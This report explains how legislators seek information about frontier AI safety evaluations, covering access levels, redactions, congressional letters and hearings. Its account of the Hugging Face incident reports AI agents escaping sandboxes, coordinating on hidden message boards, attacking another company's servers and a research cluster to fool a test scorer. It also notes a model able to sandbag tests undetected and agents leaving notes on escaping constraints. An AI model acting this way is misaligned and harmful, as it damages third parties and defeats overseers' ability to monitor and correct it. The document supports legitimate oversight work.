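# How Legislators Obtain Information About Frontier AI Safety Testing

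## What safety evaluations record and who in a legislature can ask for them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, a developer runs safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous and whether its safeguards hold. Dangerous behavior includes helping with biological weapons, breaking into computer systems and trying to deceive the model's supervisors. Developers publish a summary of the results and keep most of the detail private. Government institutes and outside evaluators run further tests, usually on terms the developers have agreed to.

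Legislators write the laws on AI, vote on the budgets of the institutes that test it and question the ministers and officials responsible, so they have reason to want details of the safety tests. They can seek them through letters, hearings, subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents), closed briefings, audit offices, parliamentary questions and disclosure laws. The options open to a member depend on the country and on whether the member's party controls the chamber. Members outside the governing majority have the fewest, and it is unclear whether these give them real information or mainly a public platform.

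### One test, from design to release

The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images, is a simple example. Human experts scored 0.221 on average, or about 22%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, counts any score at or above that average as notable. The test's design consists of the questions, the scoring rule and this threshold.

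Testers then ask the model the questions repeatedly. Each run produces a log of the prompt, the model's answer, the score and often the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because refusals make a model look less capable than it is. The model averaged 0.58 on the virology questions, more than twice the expert score.

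Small choices at this stage can change the scores. Anthropic had recently updated its version of the test to suit newer models. Two older models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored 0.59 and 0.55 on the updated version, but 0.56 and 0.59 on the previous one. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, which seems fair because every score is so far above the experts'. If the scores had been close to the benchmark, the choice of version could have decided the result.

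Next, the developer's staff weigh the score with other evidence in internal reports. For Mythos 5.1, that evidence included scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology tasks, both above the benchmark of 0.80, and a DNA design test in which the model met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Invited specialists also rated how much the model helped them. Two of the chemists rated its help as equal to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third rated it zero. Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. It released Fable 5.1 for general use with real-time filters on dangerous biology, limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, and published the system card, the document in which a developer summarises its safety evaluations.

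The test score informed that decision but did not determine it. Much depended on Anthropic's thresholds, which can change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model with the same test results could meet the old threshold but not the new one. Developers set such thresholds in published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard for outsiders to tell whether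 a company had kept its commitments. A legislator who wants to judge a release therefore needs to know the company's decision rule as well as the test results.

### Four levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies what outside testers receive by their access to the model, the information they get about it and the time they have. A simpler scale of four levels is enough for legislators.

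| Level | What the reader has | What the reader can check | What the reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published summary | A system card or a shorter overview | Whether the conclusion fits the reported scores and the company's own thresholds | How testers ran the tests; which results the company left out |
| Full report | The unredacted report, with methods and reasoning | Whether the argument holds; whether the redactions matter | Whether the report matches the logs |
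| Underlying records | Logs, prompts, scoring rules and internal working papers | Whether the scores are right and the testing was thorough | How the model behaves in tests that nobody ran |
| Use of the model | The ability to run new tests | Whether results repeat; whether the developer missed something | How the developer uses and supervises the model internally |

Published summaries vary a good deal in what they disclose. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that system cards often omitted methods and sometimes did not name the outside evaluators. OpenAI's short, seven-point *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The overview does not give the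 criteria for a flag, which readers have to look up in the longer documents behind it. OpenAI also discloses that Astra can deliberately underperform in tests without detection when researchers push it to evade monitoring, so even an accurately reported low score needs further checking.

The value of a full report is clearest when a reviewer disagrees with the developer. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had given METR five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A legislator with only the public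 version might have suspected the same weakness but could not have known whether the missing passages fixed it.

Underlying records let a reader check a report's conclusions. Charnock and colleagues point out that transcripts can show whether a poor score reflects a real limit or a careless test. Transcripts can also show whether a developer reported only the results it got with safeguards switched on, and they may show that the model recognised it was being tested and behaved accordingly. Members of Congress have begun to ask for this kind of material. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security testing, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, sent a follow-up letter pressing the company for the task prompts and for what the models' reasoning showed. The office also asked which models and what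 period the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's own review had covered.

Testers' access to a model ranges from sending it prompts to inspecting its internal calculations. The value of deeper access depends partly on how far the tester trusts the developer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors who had to catch a developer passing off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Across 1,500 small models, access to the internals was decisive for this task. The number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more when the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently. These models were much smaller than frontier models, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the intuition that auditors need more access to catch a dishonest developer than to check an honest one.

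Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, but the British government's institute and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Few legislators could analyze logs or test a model themselves, so they would need an audit office or independent experts to do it.

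### Who holds the results

Developers hold by far the most information about safety evaluations. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and a developer decides what goes into its own system card.

Outside evaluators such as METR hold part of the record, under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues note that these evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Their access has nevertheless deepened. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities unknown to the company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR stated that,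 except where the report noted otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets a legislator learn from someone other than the company whether the redactions matter.

Other reviews had tighter terms. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers worked from seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report.

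Governments hold a third set of results. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* covers its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the renegotiation of older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has about $10 million a year and no permanent director. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* says it has stopped publishing its research. In October 2026 the administration was planning to have three of the center's senior officials report to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A member of Congress looking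 for the center's findings may therefore have to ask in more than one place.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its budget is about eight times as large, and because it belongs to a government department, a minister answers for it in Parliament. Both institutes have found problems before release that developers then fixed. Both also test largely under voluntary agreements, so an institute that passes a developer's confidential material to legislators may find the developer less forthcoming with the next model.

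### Why holders keep material back

Some of the detail is dangerous to disclose. A transcript of a successful biology test may contain usable information about a pathogen, and a log of a defeated safeguard shows others how to defeat it again. A description of how a company guards its models and monitors its systems would also help anyone planning to break in.

The commercial reason for withholding test details is to protect trade secrets. Test reports can reveal how a company selects its training data or builds the software around its model, and Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigned to words. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text because of misuse risk, or because it was commercially sensitive and no public benefit justified disclosing it. Anthropic showed the redacted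 text to METR and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

Tests also lose their value once people know the questions. If the virology questions leaked onto the internet, later models could learn the answers in training, and a high score would reflect memorization. Developers could also tune a model to pass. An evaluator may therefore have good reason to withhold the questions even if it is willing to release the results.

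These are real reasons not to make every log public, but they do not cover everything a company might prefer to keep quiet. Charnock and colleagues list reputational and legal exposure among developers' worries about embedded evaluators, and argue that redactions should never hide a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Readers outside the company often cannot tell whether a redaction was made for a legitimate reason or to hide such a finding. In one public risk report from Anthropic, for example, the table of contents lists an appendix whose title is missing.

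Even if the material should not be published, some people could still be allowed to see it. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms inside the banks they examine, and experts in American patent cases read source code on secured computers and may not copy it. Legislatures could adopt similar arrangements if members accepted limits on what they may repeat.

### Majority and minority members

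Majority members belong to the party or coalition that controls the chamber, and all other members are in the minority. In most legislatures, majority or minority status matters more than seniority or expertise.

In the United States Congress, the majority party in each chamber sets the agenda. It chairs the committees and holds most of the seats on them. The chair decides which hearings to hold, and a subpoena needs the chair's signature or a majority vote. The ranking member, the most senior minority member of a committee, can write letters, question witnesses and ask the audit office for an investigation, but cannot normally compel anyone to answer. In 2025 and 2026 Republicans held both chambers and the presidency, so Democrats had to seek information about federal AI testing from a Republican administration without controlling any committee.

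Other legislatures give rights to minorities of their members. In the German Bundestag, a quarter of the members can require the chamber to set up a committee of inquiry, even if the governing coalition objects. The British House of Commons gives minorities weaker rights. Opposition members chair some of the select committees that examine the work of government departments, and any backbencher can send ministers written questions. But government members usually hold most of the committee seats, so an opposition chair needs some of their votes.

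### Scrutiny and display

Formal rights are a poor guide to how much a member learns. Scrutiny here means obtaining information that was not public and being able to have it checked and act on it. Display means an exchange that draws attention to an issue but yields no new information that can be checked. Display can embarrass a company into changing its policy or put a subject on the agenda, but a member who has only drawn attention to a test still does not know whether the company ran it properly.

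We can judge each route by asking whether the information was new, whether someone could check it, and whether the member could act on it. Suppose a chief executive tells a hearing that a model scored 0.58 on a virology test. If the figure is already in the system card, the member has learned nothing. If the executive adds that an earlier version scored higher, that is new, but nobody can check it without the logs. A closed briefing might supply the logs but forbid the member to mention them. The information would then be new and checkable, but it is doubtful that the member could act on it.

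The last question is the hardest for minority members, who lack the votes to pass a law or cut a budget. To act on the information, they usually have to take it to someone with power, such as an auditor, a regulator, a court, a few members of the majority or the voters. Confidentiality terms can bar them from sharing it with most of these.

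## Letters from individual members to AI companies

Any member of Congress can write to an AI company and ask how it tests its models. The member doesn't need a committee seat or the majority's permission. The company has no duty to reply, even if the letter sets a deadline. Members of both parties routinely send such letters. In December 2025, for example, Sen. Katie Britt's office announced that senators of both parties had asked eight companies for timely and consistent safety disclosures (*U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, 2025).

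Companies often answer members' letters even when they don't have to. If a company doesn't reply, the member can tell the press, and replying takes little effort when the company can point to something it has already published. Members also vote on bills that affect the company, and a member in the minority may later be in the majority. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will control committee subpoenas from January 2027. A briefing in the National Law Review advises companies to prepare by choosing a response team and listing their safety incidents. A company that ignored a Democratic letter in August 2026 risked getting the same questions under subpoena a few months later.

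Letters from officials with enforcement powers can put more pressure on a company. On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws that many of them enforce, and asked it to preserve all potentially relevant records. This was also only a request, but they could back it with the threat of a lawsuit, unlike the House members who wrote to OpenAI about the same events six days later.

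### The Hugging Face incident

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers designed to limit what they could reach, and gave many of them no access to the internet or to one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first sign that this isolation had failed came on 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. Agents began using the service as a message board, and on 26 May one used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened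 to erase the message board, and testing resumed.

One of the tests was ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent has to break into software in a specified way and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks set up a new message board on 8 July. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took credentials and some private data.

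Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to check whether the break-in affected its own data, still unaware that its own agents were responsible. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, which by then had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI publicly disclosed its responsibility on 21 July.

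Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later reached a different view. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden codes. The agents expected the scorer to reject codes obtained by the wrong method, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. OpenAI's scorer never checked the method, so the attack could not have improved their results. OpenAI's post, published the same day, also describes the agents' concern with the scorer but still gives the search for solutions online as a main reason for the attack.

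### The August letter

On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked OpenAI to publish the logs of the July incident and to answer 23 numbered questions by 24 August (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). They asked when OpenAI had learned of the attack, which models took part, how it had monitored them and whether anyone had warned it. They also asked how often OpenAI's models had acted outside their authorised boundaries in the past year, and how the company had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, its rules on which safeguards a dangerous capability requires.

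Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* covers a similar letter to Anthropic with 22 signatories. A third letter that day asked the Speaker of the House for hearings with the companies' chief executives, and it received almost all the coverage, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Delia Ramirez, who signed the OpenAI letter, had already joined a Republican subcommittee chairman in requesting a briefing from OpenAI (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*).

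The members could ask only about what they had already heard. They wrote about a single AI agent, although hundreds had taken part. They also did not mention the message board, even though OpenAI staff had described it at a security conference a few days earlier. Two of their sharpest questions came from Reuters reporting. One was about earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, and the other was about notes an agent had left on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints.

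Before the letter arrived, OpenAI had also committed to publishing an account. In a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted on 24 July, it promised a technical report once its review was complete, and on 29 July it agreed terms with the outside researchers. Both reports came out on 26 August, two days after the members' deadline. The letter may have influenced what OpenAI put in its report, but there is no evidence that it did.

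### What OpenAI's reply added

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. According to a follow-up letter of 2 September (Casar, 2026), the company referred the members to its conference presentation, its blog post, the outside researchers' report, and technical reports by Hugging Face and by JFrog, the maker of the internal service that the agents had exploited.

Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), based on a copy of the reply, reports that OpenAI was developing automated shutdown for AI systems, would watch its agents' actions more closely and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out that OpenAI had already announced the shutdown work. The other two measures also appear in OpenAI's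 post of 26 August. OpenAI did not send the logs.

The reply therefore seems to have added very little. The members learned a lot in August, but mostly from public documents.

| Subject | Public before the letter | Published on 26 August | Still undisclosed, according to Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | The announcements of 16 and 21 July; the use of message boards since May | Dated events from 12 May to 19 July, including missed warnings | How many times models reached the internet without authorisation |
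| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, more capable model, both with reduced safeguards | An internal research model ran about 95% of the attacking agents | How OpenAI classified the models under its own framework, and when |
| Monitoring | News reports of disconnected monitoring in earlier tests | Monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations | What happened in the earlier tests |
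| Agents' reasoning | That they were trying to cheat on a test | Excerpts from their reasoning; a description of their instructions | The logs, the task prompt and the scoring incentives |
| Damage | Unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems | The theft of credentials and limited private data | What the agents kept and where it went |

Some of the new material answered the members' questions quite directly. They had asked when OpenAI could have stopped the attack. OpenAI wrote in its post that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

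Casar listed nine unanswered questions, five of which appear in the last column of the table. He also asked how often models used inside OpenAI had acted outside their authorised boundaries in the past year, whether the company had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident, and whether it had found every unauthorised action. The ninth question was whether OpenAI would guarantee that nothing similar could happen again, and whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had the necessary guardrails.

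Some of these gaps matter more than others. No developer could honestly give such a guarantee, so a legislator learns little from OpenAI's silence on that point. The missing task prompt, which Forlini also noticed, matters somewhat more, but Wijk and colleagues describe its main content: agents had to use only the specified method and would fail if they used another. The classification under the Preparedness Framework matters most. If OpenAI had rated the models as needing safeguards that it had not put in place, it broke its own rules. A legislator needs to know the rating and its date to judge whether that happened.

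OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping the logs private. They record successful attacks on real companies, and Casar wanted OpenAI to publish them, which is a much bigger request than asking to inspect them in confidence. OpenAI also let the outside researchers read roughly 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning unredacted. It paused some training and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, at what it called significant cost.

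None of this explains why OpenAI withheld a risk rating, a date or a count of incidents, which would not help an attacker. It may have had legal reasons. The attorneys general had already warned OpenAI about possible violations, and an admission to Congress that required safeguards were missing could have helped them build a case. That is only a guess, but it would fit with OpenAI being much more open about how its agents behaved than about whether it had followed its own framework.

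Anthropic answered its letter on 24 August, the day of the deadline, and its reply seems to have been more substantive. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic wrote that the earliest of its three incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. In one case, a model recognised that its next step would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Casar was not satisfied with this reply either, because Anthropic had also withheld its logs. Because OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run, Casar asked whether Anthropic would pause comparable runs until METR had finished an independent review of the three incidents. Casar also asked Anthropic to commit to a report as detailed as OpenAI's.

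### The outside investigation

OpenAI's reply relied partly on the METR and Redwood report. Casar objected that OpenAI had given the researchers, whom he called "hand-picked investigators", six days of supervised access, had not shown them all the models' output and had confined them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers' account confirms most of this, with some qualifications.

OpenAI did set the dates, telling the researchers that agents had first gained administrator access to the internal service on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. That period left out the message boards of May and early June and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. In practice the coverage was even narrower than Casar suggested, because nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

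The researchers estimate, however, that their transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board that week. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and invited the researchers back twice. The last visit came after Casar's first letter, but the researchers attribute it to gaps they had pointed out in the data. They took no payment, although they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves.

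Casar also noted that the researchers could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis, but this understated the problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so the three researchers could not read them all and gave much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The researchers could not rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose.

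Casar was too harsh on one point, writing that OpenAI had let evaluations continue after its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI told the researchers that it had paused a number of evaluations after the July alert and approved a restart on 7 July. The restart was clearly a mistake, but the company had not simply ignored the alert.

Casar's letter left out other limits on the investigation. OpenAI had added one of the seven agreed questions, and the researchers could not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved and searching the training data. The researchers could do neither with the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own staff. They did question nine OpenAI researchers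 in some depth.

The researchers state that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They add that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one. A member who wanted to know whether the missing excerpts matter could ask for the private report. That would be a far smaller request than Casar's demand for the logs, and harder to refuse on public safety grounds if the member agreed to read the report in confidence.

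Unlike the letters, the investigation still got new information to people outside OpenAI, who checked much of it against the underlying records and corrected the usual explanation of the attack. In six days the researchers used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free, and they remained unsure of parts of the analysis. Their experience suggests that Casar's office could have done little with the logs without similar resources and expertise.

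Ten House members from both parties cited the researchers' figures in a letter of 15 September urging House leaders to pass AI legislation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The members argued that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by the companies. One of them, Valerie Foushee, had also signed Casar's letter. Quick action was unlikely because, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* notes, the House was about to begin a recess that would last through the midterm elections.

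### The September letters and the 48-hour request

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote to Altman on 9 September, asking him to answer seven questions by 24 September. Blumenthal (2026) cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's public account was incomplete, a possibility Casar had raised a week earlier.

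Blumenthal asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and every website they had used to coordinate. He also asked whether OpenAI had restricted the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues had already answered much of that question by setting out the dates, questions and data that OpenAI allowed them. Blumenthal's request for any recommendations from OpenAI's safety committee that the company had rejected or not carried out was more promising, because these would be new to the public and could show what OpenAI's leaders knew. However, they are the kind of record that a company is least likely to hand over voluntarily. No reply to Blumenthal or to Casar's second letter, which had a deadline of 15 September, appears to be public.

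On 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess the safety of OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). This would help with legislators' lack of expertise, since the agencies employ specialists who could check the information. But the agencies answer to the president, so a Democratic senator would still depend on a Republican administration to learn what they found.

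Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the incident on the same day. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans responded to both senators by saying that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. At that stage, Hawley's being in the majority had not visibly affected the company's response.

According to the National Law Review, House Democratic committee leaders made a standing request that five frontier AI companies report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, including models acting against their developers' intentions. The companies are not required to agree, and there is no public sign that any has.

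Even a company that complied might not tell Congress much sooner. OpenAI roughly met a 48-hour standard, with a security alert on 19 July and a public announcement on 21 July, but the attack on Hugging Face had begun more than a week before. Anthropic did not notice its first incident for about three months. Much would depend on what counts as detection. If the 48 hours had started when an OpenAI team saw the message-board activity in late May, Congress could have heard about it some six weeks before the attack. If they had started only when OpenAI's leaders understood what had happened, members would have learned of the incident at about the same time as the public.

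## Public hearings

A company can answer a letter by pointing to documents it has already published, but a witness at a congressional hearing has to respond on the spot, in public and usually under oath. A member who gets a vague answer can ask again. However, the majority party decides whether to hold a hearing and on what topic, and it picks most of the witnesses.

### From invitation to printed record

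The chair of a committee or subcommittee schedules its hearings and normally has to announce each one at least a week ahead. The chair's staff invite the witnesses, usually after agreeing with the ranking member's staff that the minority may choose at least one. Invited witnesses can decline. Those who accept submit written testimony, which is often much more detailed than what they say aloud.

The House cybersecurity subcommittee's hearing on AI security on 4 June 2026 followed the usual pattern. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) contains the transcript. The chairman, Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, made an opening statement and swore in the four witnesses. Each witness then had five minutes to summarise their testimony. Members asked questions in order of seniority and had five minutes each per round.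 Only four members asked questions, so there was time for a second round and the start of a third. At the end, Ogles told the witnesses that members might send more questions, asked them to reply in writing and kept the record open for 10 days.

A member's five minutes cover both questions and answers, so there is little time to pursue an evasive reply. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, asked what would stop a developer from selling a dangerous model to the highest bidder. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, replied that freely downloadable models were only a couple of months behind anyway. Magaziner took back the floor to disagree, and his turn ended before any witness said what would stop such a sale.

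Written questions avoid this problem. A member can ask for an exact figure or a document, and staff or outside experts can help draft the questions. They are probably the most useful part of a hearing for a minority member who wants test results. But a witness can still answer late or vaguely, and replies that appear only in the printed record can take months to reach the public. *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record of a hearing held on 10 September 2025, comes from a file dated 9 February 2026. By then, developers may have replaced the models discussed at the hearing.

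### The House hearing of 4 June

Google, a frontier developer, sent Sandra Joyce to the June hearing. She leads a team that tracks hackers and criminals, and is not responsible for safety evaluations. Chris Meserole came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other two witnesses were Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for privacy and free expression online, and Cable.

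No member asked about the results of a developer's safety evaluations. Ogles and Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked mostly about China and about protecting small hospitals and water utilities. Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the ranking member, asked mostly about government surveillance and about who would be responsible if an AI system shut down a city's water supply by mistake. Guariglia said he didn't know who would be responsible.

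Magaziner came closest to asking about safety testing. Anthropic had given defenders early access to its model Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, and Magaziner worried that the next developer might not be so careful. He asked whether the government's vetting of new models, which was voluntary under an executive order President Trump had signed two days earlier, should become mandatory, and which agency should do it. These are sensible questions for drafting a law, but a witness can answer them without disclosing any test results.

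The written testimony gave members better opportunities for questions. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026) states that frontier models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise" but cites no test to support this. All ten footnotes cite Google's own publications. A member could have asked which attacks Google had tried on its Gemini models, how many had succeeded and whether anyone outside the company had checked the results.

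Meserole's testimony did include test results. Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a common test of hacking ability, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network built by the UK's AISI. Both results were already public.

The hearing did bring out some less familiar information. Meserole said that concerns about antitrust law had kept the forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ogles then invited the witnesses to send proposals for changing the rules. This is roughly how a hearing should work, although the exchange was about cooperation between companies, not their safety tests.

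The most striking disclosure came from a member, Magaziner, who said that some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him privately that they had used Mythos to find thousands of vulnerabilities they hadn't known about. He did not name them, citing confidentiality, so nobody else could check the claim. He seems to have learned more about the practical effects of a frontier model in private meetings than from the witnesses.

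The next day the House Homeland Security Committee's Republican majority issued a press release titled *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). Joyce and Cable had both stressed that need, but Joyce had also told the subcommittee twice that AI was too important not to regulate, which the headline left out.

### What the minority can insist on

Ramirez put all her questions to Guariglia, who was probably the Democrats' choice of witness. Committees usually settle such choices informally, but both chambers also have formal rules for minority witnesses. Under House Rule XI, a majority of a committee's minority members can ask the chair, before a hearing ends, to let them call their own witnesses on the same subject for at least one day. Senate Rule XXVI gives minority members nearly the same right on every committee except Appropriations.

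The minority can use this right only when a committee is already holding a hearing on the subject, and the chair controls the timetable. In December 2019 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, then in the minority, asked for a day to hear their own witnesses during the impeachment of President Trump. The Democratic chairman, Jerrold Nadler, ruled that the committee could vote on the articles of impeachment first, and it did.

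The minority's right to call witnesses only allows it to invite them. If a developer's chief executive refuses, the minority needs a subpoena, which it cannot normally issue without the majority's help. The rule therefore works best with people who want to testify, such as academics, campaigners and former employees. They can explain what a developer has published and why it may be inadequate, but they rarely have the test logs or the authority to release them.

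Minority members control their own five minutes of questioning and can use them to raise other subjects. On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI and telecommunications networks. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking member of the full committee, used it to argue that federal agencies should lead the testing of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. The committee also published a transcript of her exchanges, *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026), with a link to the video. The hearing let Cantwell state her position publicly, but witnesses called to discuss telecommunications are unlikely to know much about a developer's unpublished tests.

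### The request to Speaker Johnson

Nineteen House Democrats, led by Ramirez and Greg Casar, asked Speaker Mike Johnson on 10 August to work with House committees to immediately schedule open hearings with OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. They wanted to know what had caused the companies' security incidents, whether negligence had contributed, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. Johnson's spokesman had not responded when MeriTalk reported the request.

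The Speaker does not normally schedule committee hearings, but as the leader of the majority he could have encouraged a chair to hold one. The Democrats had little alternative, because they could not use the minority witness rule when the House was not holding a hearing on the incidents.

There is no public sign that the House held the hearings before its long recess for the midterm elections. Johnson and President Trump met AI executives behind closed doors on 29 September, seven weeks after members had asked to question the executives in public. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), the White House announced that the executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values, which Trump called "morally binding". The document described controls and audits that companies should adopt, but members could not enforce it.

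### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called what seems to have been the first congressional hearing devoted to the Hugging Face incident, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks." He chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that normally deals with disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He invited Altman, who declined.

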